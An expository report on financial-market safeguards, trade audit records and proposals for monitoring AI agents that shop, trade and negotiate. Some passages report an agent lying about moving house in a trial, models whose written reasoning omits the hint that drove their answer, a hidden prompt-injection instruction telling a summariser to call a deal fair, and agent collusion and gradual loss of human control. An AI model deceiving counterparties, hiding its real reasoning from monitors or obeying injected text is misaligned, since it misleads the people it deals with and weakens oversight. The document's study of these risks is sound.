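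The case for price bands is strongest because they directly prevent the most absurd trades and leave the rest of the market open. They hurt people who have good reason to trade at a price outside the band, and funds whose holdings stop trading. Market-wide halts do more harm because they shut out everyone, and there is less evidence that they help. Order limits do little harm when a firm sets them well, but outsiders usually learn that a limit was bad only after it has failed.

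Several US exchanges plan to trade shares through the night, when there are fewer buyers and sellers, though they know little about this market. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets fixed price bands of 20% from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., due to begin on 6 December 2026. If a share closes at $50 and last trades at $54 before 7:45 p.m., it can trade overnight between $40 (20% below the close) and $64.80 (20% above the later price). Reaching either limit will not automatically pause trading, but the exchange that lists the share may halt it for the rest of the night.

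In *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges concede that the bands may keep some prices from adjusting to news. They plan to study the first months of overnight trading before proposing permanent limits. They expect those limits to move with the price, as the daytime bands do.

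## Records and monitoring tools

Price bands and order limits can reduce the damage from a failure, but investigators need compatible records from several companies' systems to find out what caused it and who should pay.

### Every US order in one database

Two years after the flash crash, the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) required the exchanges and FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, to build one database of orders in US shares and options. They reported it fully implemented in July 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

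Each record describes one event in the life of an order, such as a broker receiving it, passing it to another firm or an exchange, changing it, cancelling it or executing it. A record of a new order gives the share, time, price, quantity, a code for the account, and whether the order is to buy or sell. Each firm labels the order with its own number as it passes the order along. The database links these numbers in what the SEC calls a "daisy chain" and gives the chain a single identifier.

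The older system, known as "blue sheets" after the colour of the original paper forms, covers only completed trades, so it misses a spoofer's cancelled orders, which the audit trail includes.

In 2016 the planners expected the database to take in 58 billion records a day. In 2024 it took in about 610 billion events per trading day, or 154 trillion over the year. One reason is the growth of options trading. Option quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The SEC had estimated running costs of about $56 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. After several rounds of cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million, or roughly $1 per million events at the 2024 volume.

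Regulators receive trading records after a delay. Firms report by 8 a.m. on the day after a trade, and regulators can see the raw data a day later. Firms have until the third day to correct errors, and the corrected, linked records are due on the sixth.

### What the audit trail has caught

A fraud case provides the best evidence that the database helps. The SEC alleged that Lawrence Billimek, who worked for a large asset manager, told Alan Williams about the firm's big trades in advance, and that Williams traded first. The scheme brought in more than $47 million. SEC staff used the audit trail to uncover the trading and work out how it made money.

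ThinkAdvisor's *Retiree Gets Jail for 47M Insider Trading Scheme* (2025) reports that the case involved nearly 1,700 intraday trades, and that legal experts thought it would not have come to light without the database. That is plausible, because any one trade could have been luck, and the pattern appears only when someone compares two customers' trades over several years. The case shows that the database can expose people who cheat, but it is weaker evidence that the database can explain how programs behave together.

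SEC staff used account codes to follow groups of traders when they studied the surge in GameStop shares in January 2021. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *An Academic Critique of the SEC’s GameStop Report* (2022) objects that these codes do not identify unique customers, since one customer can have several accounts and one account can have several customers. The staff's data also began on 24 December 2020, so they could not see the positions traders had built up earlier.

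The records contain errors too. *FINRA Is Closely Watching for Inaccurate CAT Reporting* (Grygo, 2024) reports that FINRA's head of enforcement spoke in 2024 of "millions if not billions" of late or inaccurate order events. FINRA runs automated searches for manipulation on this data and fined the broker Instinet $3.8 million over its reporting failures, according to Katten's *FINRA Settles First Significant CAT Reporting Enforcement Action*.

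### Disputes over privacy, access and cost

The original plan put customers' names, addresses and birth dates in the database. Critics feared hackers and government surveillance, and the SEC removed the requirements in stages, ending in January 2026. A code still links one customer's trades across different brokers, but a regulator has to ask the broker for the customer's name. FINRA's *CAT Should Be Modified to Cease Collecting Personal Information on Retail Investors* describes the same two-step process as normal practice before the database existed. Investigations are slower without the names, but the database still shows the sequence of events.

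The audit-trail database has made the market easier for regulators to observe but no more transparent to anyone else, because only the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA can use the data. *Government in the Dark*, by the securities industry association SIFMA, complains that the SEC based proposed rules on audit-trail data that the public could not check, and that the SEC would not start processing SIFMA's request for information for three years or more. The complaint comes from firms the rules would bind, but it is fair.

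The argument over who pays has lasted longer. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that a federal court struck down the funding plan in July 2025. In March 2026 the SEC approved a version that splits the cost of each trade equally between the buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and the exchange or FINRA, but limits collection from brokers to two years. It charges by shares traded, which the SEC considers a reasonable proxy for the burden each firm creates, whereas an earlier plan would have charged most brokers by the number of messages they sent. Charging by shares traded favors firms whose programs cancel most of their orders, because the messages from canceled orders take up space in the database but don't increase the firm's fees.

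On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail database and pay for it with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Firms would keep reporting much the same data. The deadline for comments is 25 January 2027 (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*).

### Europe's clocks and algorithm codes

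The SEC's proposal would require most firms' clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of official time. Since 2018, the European Union has required high-frequency traders and the fastest exchanges to stay within 100 microseconds, a standard 500 times stricter.

The difference matters when an investigator compares two firms' records. If one clock runs 50 milliseconds fast and the other 50 milliseconds slow, they differ by 100 milliseconds, long enough for more than 3,400 of the fastest reactions in the London data. Under the European limit, the two clocks could differ by at most 200 microseconds. That is still too much when one firm won a race by 5 or 10 microseconds, and only the exchange's own clock, which times both messages on arrival, can show which firm was first.

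European rules also require firms to identify their trading programs. When a firm reports a trade, it must name the person or program that decided to make the trade and the one that decided how to carry it out. A program gets a code, which the firm must use consistently. Exchanges keep these codes with the orders for five years and give them to regulators on request. The London messages from 2015 predate this rule, so they identify firms but not programs.

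A regulator can use the codes to identify which program to ask about, but not to learn what it does. The firm assigns them, and a neural network that the firm retrains every night may keep the same code while its behaviour changes. There is little public evidence of how often regulators have used the codes to solve a case.

### Rebuilding ten seconds

Suppose a US share falls from $40 to $38.40 in ten seconds, just inside its price band, and recovers within a minute. An investigator with the audit trail first collects every event in that share, starting a few minutes before the fall. She replays the new orders, changes, cancellations and trades to rebuild each exchange's order book at any moment. She finds that the number of shares buyers were bidding for dropped from 60,000 to 8,000 in the third second, mostly because firms cancelled their orders.

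She then traces the sales that pushed the price down. The linked identifiers connect 300 small orders on eight exchanges to one order for 150,000 shares, which a broker received two seconds before the fall. The customer's code shows whether the same customer was also trading through other brokers, perhaps placing and cancelling orders to mislead people. She asks the broker for the customer's name.

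Suppose twelve firms cancelled their bids and an investigator wants to know which firm cancelled first. If two of them sent cancellations to the same exchange, its records give the order of arrival. If they used different exchanges and the firms' own clocks put the cancellations 20 milliseconds apart, the true order may be the reverse. In Europe the investigator could also see whether a single program at each firm was responsible, while in the United States she would have to ask the firms.

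If the selling began in futures, she also needs CME's records, which the audit trail does not include, and has to match the two sets herself.

She can now reconstruct the event well but cannot explain it. She needs the firms' settings and internal logs to learn why each program cancelled. To find out whether a smaller sale would have caused the same fall, she would need a simulation in which the programs can react differently.

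### Checking who may sell an advertisement

In advertising, the equivalent tools are three standards from IAB Tech Lab. A publisher posts a file called *ads.txt* on its website, listing the companies that may sell its space and the account number each should use. Each exchange posts a *sellers.json* file, which identifies the owner of each account. The *supply-chain object* is included in the bid request and lists every company that handled the sale.

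Suppose a newspaper's ads.txt file lists two routes for selling its ad space. The newspaper sells directly through an exchange called Alpha, using account 1234, and it lets a reseller called Beta sell its space on Alpha through account 900. Alpha sends out a bid request for a slot on the newspaper's site, with account number 7788. The buyer's software does not find that account in the newspaper's file, so it does not bid. The fraudster who owns account 7788 can claim to be the newspaper but cannot easily fake the account number, because Alpha fills in the number of the account it will pay.

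If the request comes through account 900 instead, the software also checks that the supply-chain object lists Beta first and Alpha second. Beta's sellers.json should show that the newspaper owns the account from which Beta got the slot, and Alpha's should show that Beta owns account 900. If a company is missing from the chain, the buyer can reject the request or bid less.

Muhammad Ahmad Bashir and colleagues tracked ads.txt for 15 months and reported in 2019 that, among the 100,000 most popular websites, over 60% of publishers using real-time bidding had adopted it. But many files contained errors. The files also offer protection only if buyers check them, and the researchers saw major exchanges buying space from sellers the publisher had not listed.

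Later work by Yash Vekaria and colleagues found that misinformation sites got around the standards by sharing seller accounts with unrelated sites. Reputable brands then bought space on the misinformation sites without knowing it. The accounts were real, and the software could not tell which site received the money.

These files show who took part in a sale but not what each company charged, so they could not have explained the 15% of spending that PwC failed to trace. They also do not show whether the reader was human.

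### Identifiers and mandates for AI agents

In the 2024 paper *Visibility into AI Agents*, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring for AI agents. An identifier shows the other party that it is dealing with an agent and who is responsible for that agent. A log records what the agent received and did. Monitoring software checks for problems as the agent works and can block an action. Chan and colleagues also warned that such records threaten users' privacy and could give a lot of power to the companies that hold them.

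Chan and his co-authors suggest giving an identifier to each *instance* of a system, such as one conversation, as well as to the model. A single model may be negotiating for a million people at once, so its name alone would not help someone trace a bad deal.

Developers have been slow to provide even basic identification for their agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, covers 30 agents. Only seven had stable, published technical details that let a website recognise their traffic, and only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically, which makes them hard to fake. For 25 of the 30, the developer had disclosed no results from its own safety tests. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots appeared later and are not in the index.

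Payment companies have a stronger reason to want records, because somebody has to bear the loss when a purchase goes wrong. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed *mandates*. If the user is present, the shop signs the contents of the basket and the user signs to approve them. If the user is absent, they sign instructions in advance, for example to buy one pair of running shoes for no more than $120 before Friday. The bank can then check the agent's purchase against those instructions, and if the agent buys a second pair, the user can show that nobody authorised it.

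A signature proves who agreed to what and that nobody changed the text afterwards, but not that the deal was good. The employee whose agent accepted $38 for a broken bicycle in Anthropic's trial might well have signed a mandate to sell at that price.

Incident reports cover rare, serious failures. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law is aimed at catastrophic harm, so a thousand customers whose agents overpaid would probably never appear in a report.

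### What readable messages leave out

Agents that negotiate in plain English leave a record that people can check without special training, whereas an order book contains no sentences to read. In Anthropic's trial, anyone reading the messages could see that an agent had falsely claimed to be moving house.

The first obstacle to monitoring is volume. Suppose 10 million people each have an agent that exchanges 1,000 words a week with sellers' agents. A person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week can read 600,000 words, so reading everything would take nearly 17,000 full-time staff. The volume may also grow quickly. Tomašev and colleagues expect competition for better deals to push agents into "high-frequency negotiation", much as competition pushed traders towards faster machines.

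An agent's written reasoning may also leave out the real cause of an action. In a 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with a hint to the answer. When the hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a reader cannot tell from a transcript alone whether it omits the real cause. A better test is to change an agent's written plan and see whether its actions change, as Fish and her co-authors did in their pricing experiments.

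Even when records are honest and readable, they may be split among different companies. The buyer's AI company has the reasoning of the buyer's agent, the seller's AI company has the reasoning of the seller's agent, and the payment firm has the mandate. Tomašev and his co-authors note that perhaps nobody can see the state of the whole system. An investigator could join the records if every company passed along a shared number for each negotiation, but a company that expects to lose the dispute has little reason to help.

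### Software that reads the records

When there are too many messages for people to read, AI can summarise them. People then have to trust the summariser, and its errors are harder to notice than a missing record.

Suppose monitoring software screens a million negotiations, of which 100 involve fraud. It catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest negotiations. Staff receive about 10,090 alerts, and only 90 are real. If they make the software less sensitive, they get fewer alerts but miss more frauds, and nobody will know how many. A dishonest seller can also hide an instruction in its messages telling the summariser to describe the deal as fair, as in the prompt-injection attacks on shopping agents.

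People can manage these problems if they keep the original records and use them. They can plant known frauds to measure how many the software finds, and read a random sample of the negotiations it did not flag. A second model from another company might catch some errors, though different models often make the same mistakes. A summary without the original records is much less useful because nobody can check it against them.

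### Few tools work while events are happening

| Tool | Following events live | Reconstructing them | Explaining them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US audit trail | No | Yes, for shares and options | Shows who acted, not why |
| European clocks and algorithm codes | No | Yes | Show which program to examine |
| Advertising identity files | Software checks each bid | Show who handled a sale | No |
| Agent identifiers | Show who is responsible, if the other side checks | Yes, with logs | No |
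| Agent logs and messages | Only with automatic monitoring | Yes, if companies share them | In part |
| Signed mandates | Software checks each payment | Show what the user approved | No |
| Incident reports | No | For serious cases | Sometimes |

Software runs the live checks without a person watching, and they cover narrow questions, such as whether a seller is on a list. Audits of a seller's regret work only on past prices.

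*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) proposes a drift monitor for trading agents that comes closer to live monitoring. It is meant to catch changes in how an agent decides, for example after a supplier updates a model that the firm cannot inspect. The monitor needs only the agent's decisions and the costs the agent faced, and it calculates their *covariance*, a measure of how closely the two move together.

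Suppose an agent buys 300 shares when trading costs 1 cent a share and 100 when it costs 3 cents, and the two costs are equally common. The average cost is 2 cents and the average purchase is 200 shares, so the covariance is −100. After an update, the agent buys 200 shares whatever the cost. Its average purchase is the same and no order breaks a limit, but the covariance is now zero, so the monitor raises an alarm. Staff would know from the alarm that something had changed, but not what it was.

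Aldridge and Krawciw tested the monitor only on artificial data. It also covers one firm at a time, so it could show every agent behaving normally while their combined trades drove a price down. Many firms may not be ready to use even this monitor. Of 75 large US money managers that told the SEC they use AI, only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it. The same paper's figure that 88% of finance professionals have no working framework for AI agents comes from a LinkedIn poll that anyone could choose to answer.

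## Which lessons carry over to AI agents

Warnings about AI agents often start with the 2010 flash crash. Tomašev and colleagues call it a "critical cautionary tale" and fear that a similar crash among AI agents could spread to the rest of the economy. The comparison depends on three claims: programs that react to one another can cause unintended failures, AI agents will react to one another in much the same way, and financial market safeguards would also work on agents.

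There is good evidence that interacting programs can cause unintended failures. The two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs caused one, though each did only a single multiplication. The flash crash is a less clear example than Tomašev and his co-authors suggest, because it also involved a mutual fund's huge sale, and the high-frequency firms traded much as usual.

AI agents are less certain to interact in the same way. A language model usually takes seconds to choose an action, so agents may never compete over microseconds. However, the booksellers' prices spiraled with only one round of changes a day. Agents rarely followed the crowd in experiments, but they can still act alike if they use similar models and read the same news.

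Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested this with three recent language models. Each model sold its whole holding after one fake headline, and did so again after reading the false press release that erased $2.2 billion of Emulex's market value in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market, 400 agents that decided as these models did crashed the price in every run after a single fake headline. The agents didn't need to watch one another, because all their sell orders arrived within one round of decisions. Without any fake news, 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2%, about the size of the 2010 crash, to 17.3%. In a real market, the damage would depend on how much the agents owned compared with everyone else.

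Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, are wary of carrying lessons from one field to another, arguing that a financial collapse involves a pattern of interactions that probably does not occur elsewhere. They therefore worked through separate scenarios for an electricity grid, where trading agents herd or keep energy prices high, and for social welfare, where agents end up implicitly scoring people. Such scenarios help list what might go wrong, but they can't show how likely it is.

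A 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Lewis Hammond and colleagues groups the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Stock exchanges and online shops have provided plenty of evidence about miscoordination and collusion, but much less about conflict between agents that can threaten or sabotage one another.

### Conditions that made the old safeguards work

Circuit breakers, order limits and cancelled trades depend on features of an exchange that other markets may lack. Most of those features are still present when an AI agent trades shares through a broker, but many are missing when it shops and bargains across the internet.

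| Condition | Agents trading shares | Agents shopping and bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| One venue sees every action and can halt it | Holds in part | Fails |
| Actions come from a short, fixed list | Holds | Holds in part (payments) |
| Trades can be cancelled | Holds in part | Holds in part (most goods) |
| Participants are licensed and hold capital | Holds in part (brokers) | Fails |
| Good outcomes can be measured | Holds in part | Holds in part (standard goods) |

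The five-second trading pause in 2010 was easy to apply because E-minis trade on one platform. Shares trade on many, so their exchanges have to coordinate a halt. Shopping agents have no exchange. A payment company could block their payments, but it could not stop them from negotiating or making promises, and it might not know what they were buying.

An exchange accepts only a fixed list of actions, and every order states a quantity, so the exchange can reject an order for being too large. No such check can detect a misleading email from an agent to a seller. But spending limits carry over well if ordinary code enforces them, because every payment has an amount and a recipient.

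Wang and Saxena's simulations support this. In 300 runs with fake headlines, the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large companies' shares never started, because the price movements did not meet its conditions. An automatic freeze on orders, which did not wait for the language model to respond, and a hard limit on losses outside the model did prevent the crashes. Wang and Saxena also inspected the code of seven academic designs for trading agents and found that none had such a limit on losses or positions, though commercial systems may be better protected.

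**Cancellation.** After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled the trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones. Shops can often reverse a sale more easily, since a customer can return an unwanted snowboard. A used hotel night is harder to reverse. Disclosing information is harder still, because a seller that an agent has told its owner's highest price will still know it after the sale is cancelled.

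Knight Capital could cover the losses from its faulty order router with its rescuers' help. A shopping agent has no money of its own, and its owner may have only a credit card. The AI company could cover the loss, but Breeden says regulators and the industry still have to settle who is liable for mistaken or fraudulent agent payments.

**Measurable outcomes.** If a share trades at $40, then $16, then $40 again within a minute, the $16 price was almost certainly wrong. A buyer could spot a bad deal on a new television by comparing prices at other shops. For a building contract or the broken bicycle in Anthropic's trial, there may be nothing similar enough to compare.

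### Stopping a rush on baby formula

Suppose a false report says that a factory making infant formula has closed. A million households have told their agents to keep them supplied with it. Five companies provide the agents, each serving 200,000 households. Shops have 1.2 million tins in stock, and every agent immediately tries to order three, or 3 million in total.

Each AI company sees only its own customers' orders, and each shop sees only its own sales. If one company notices the rush and stops its agents, the other four companies' agents still try to order 2.4 million tins, twice the stock. The tins still sell out, and only the cautious company's customers are certain to get none. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to stop first.

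A regulator could order all five to stop at once, but it would need a trigger. In the stock market, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 is a trigger everyone can see. Panic buying has no such index, and a jump in orders looks the same whether the shortage is real or invented. A general halt would also interrupt agents doing unrelated work, such as one that had paid for a flight but not yet booked the hotel.

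Restarting would be harder than stopping. An exchange can reopen with an auction, but shops have nothing similar, so the same 3 million orders would arrive as soon as the agents restarted, unless someone had corrected the report first.

A limit at the shops would work better. At one tin per household, demand would fall to 1 million and 200,000 tins would be left over. An agent might try to buy one tin from each of several shops, so the shops would need a way to recognise households, which would clearly reduce privacy. But shops have one advantage over an exchange, because a tin takes hours to leave the warehouse. A shop could hold large orders from agents for an hour before packing them, and cancel the excess if the report proved false.

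### Proposals for markets with AI agents

Breeden has suggested using simulations to explore whether financial markets need a new guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also suggested exploring whether firms could build public policy goals into their agents' objectives.

In his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, considered how AI trading could threaten financial stability. He warned that neural networks could learn that they gain from making a shock worse (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous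 trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The 2025 and 2026 statements are compatible, since the first described conditions at the time and the second described what agents could do.

A market-wide stop could itself cause harm. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, calls the kill switch partly an illusion. If the switch stops a firm's programs after they have bought shares but before they sell futures to protect against a fall, the firm is left with the risk it meant to remove. Programs also supply most of the liquidity, which people could not replace at short notice. A capable program might exploit even an ordinary halt by pushing the price to the trigger to freeze out its rivals, or by taking a position that profits when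 trading reopens.

Brunnermeier would instead split the market in two, with a slow and simple venue for people and a fast one for AI traders. If the fast venue failed, regulators could switch it off and let essential trading move to the slow one. The slow venue would also preserve human trading skills. But it would be hard to get anyone to use it in normal times. If a £1 million trade costs £300 in the fast venue and £1,000 in the slow one, most pension funds will choose the fast one, and the slow venue may have almost no traders when the funds need it.

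Tomašev and his co-authors apply the idea of separation to the whole agent economy. They ask whether people design such an economy or let it grow spontaneously, and how *permeable* it is, meaning how easily trouble can spread between it and the outside world. Project Deal was designed, and its $100 budgets limited the damage it could do. Agents such as Muse spend real money in ordinary shops, which is closer to the spontaneous and highly permeable economy that Tomašev and his co-authors expect by default.

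Their suggestions include a separate currency for agents. If agents bargained with tokens, a collapse in the tokens' value would not directly empty anyone's bank account. But the tokens are useful only if people can exchange them for money or goods, and problems can spread to the wider economy through those exchanges. Tomašev and his co-authors accept that a fully sealed economy would be useless. They also point out that no single company controls how permeable the economy is, so companies would have to act together, as in the formula example.

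Human approval is another common proposal, but Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to require it for every action. Suppose an agent asks its owner to approve any payment above $100. A dishonest seller could split a $500 charge into ten payments of $50. If the limit were $10, the owner might get 150 requests a month and start approving them without reading them, much as Citigroup's trader overrode the pop-up warnings. Brunnermeier adds that approval requires understanding. If nobody can explain what the agent is about to do, the person who approves it takes on the blame without gaining any control.

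His most practical proposal may be a stress test in which a widely used AI model suddenly fails or its supplier withdraws it. Banks would have to show that they could switch to a rival model or an older version and keep essential services running. They could run this test without being able to explain any of the models.

### Losing control without a crash

People notice a crash, but they may miss the slower failure that Paul Christiano described in a 2019 essay. In his scenario, machines become very good at achieving what people can measure, such as sales or reported satisfaction, while the results drift away from what people want. In 2021 Andrew Critch imagined automated companies that mostly trade with one another. Any company that slows down to consult people loses out to its competitors, and together the companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive.

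*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could struggle to meet basic needs even in a rich economy. If consumers control a shrinking share of resources, companies may earn more by supplying AI-run businesses than by supplying people. AI systems may also outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

Suppose people now account for $80 of every $100 spent in the economy. The economy then grows tenfold, but their share falls to 20%, so they spend $200 out of $1,000. If prices stay the same, they can buy two and a half times as much. But if AI companies push the price of land and energy up tenfold, $200 buys only a quarter as much of either as $80 used to. People could then have almost unlimited entertainment and still find it hard to pay for food and heating.

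People might fail to stop this loss of legibility because each step towards it makes sense. Brunnermeier describes a loop in which interacting agents make a market too complex for people, people respond by delegating more decisions to agents, and the market becomes more complex still. Meanwhile, people lose the skills needed to take the work back, as many drivers have lost the ability to find their way without satellite navigation.

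None of the markets described earlier has gone through this process. Humans own the programs in those markets, collect the profits and can switch the programs off. The nearest case is Zhukov's advertising fraud, in which even the audience was software, but the money still came from advertisers who wanted human customers and had good reason to stop paying once they discovered the fraud.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and his co-authors. It notes that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence, although a serious failure or a political backlash could interrupt it. The history of automated markets gives this objection some support, but only for failures that people notice. Exchanges proposed new trading pauses within two weeks of the flash crash, but advertisers waited years for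 an audit of money they already suspected was going missing.

### Nobody ever understood the whole market

The economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 account of prices gives a reason to worry less about legibility. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. The price gives them enough information to act on, and no one has to understand the whole market. If markets of people can work without anyone fully understanding them, it seems odd to demand a complete understanding of markets of machines.

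Brunnermeier agrees that a society can understand something that no single member understands. But he argues that each part must make sense to someone, and that institutions must be able to detect and punish failures by the people others rely on. Doctors recommended aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked. This was safe enough because a trial does not change how aspirin works, whereas it might change how an AI agent behaves.

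He also argues that prices become harder to read when they come from models nobody can interpret. This is a serious problem for a central bank trying to infer investors' expectations from bond prices, but less of one for Hayek's manufacturer, who only has to decide how much tin to buy.

A better reply to Hayek is that the people in his markets had needs of their own. The manufacturer bought tin to make things other people wanted, and went out of business if they stopped wanting them. Workers who could not afford food could demand higher wages, change jobs, strike or vote for a different government. Nobody understood the whole market, but many people would have noticed if it had stopped meeting their needs.

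AI agents do not have to break this connection. An agent that buys groceries for a family still spends the family's money, and the family will notice if the food does not arrive. The connection is weaker when an agent gets a poor price and its owner cannot tell, as happened in Project Deal. It is weaker still when an agent works for a company whose customers are other companies' agents, because several automated decisions may then separate a purchase from any consumer. Hayek's argument is therefore a good answer to the complaint that people cannot follow everything agents do, but not to the fear that people will lose influence over the purposes agents serve.

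That influence depends partly on having an alternative. Brunnermeier notes that when a blackout hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025, card payments failed and only cash still worked. Cash was useful because some people still carried it and shops still took it. Similarly, people who wanted to stop using shopping agents would need shops that still served them directly and some idea of what things ought to cost.
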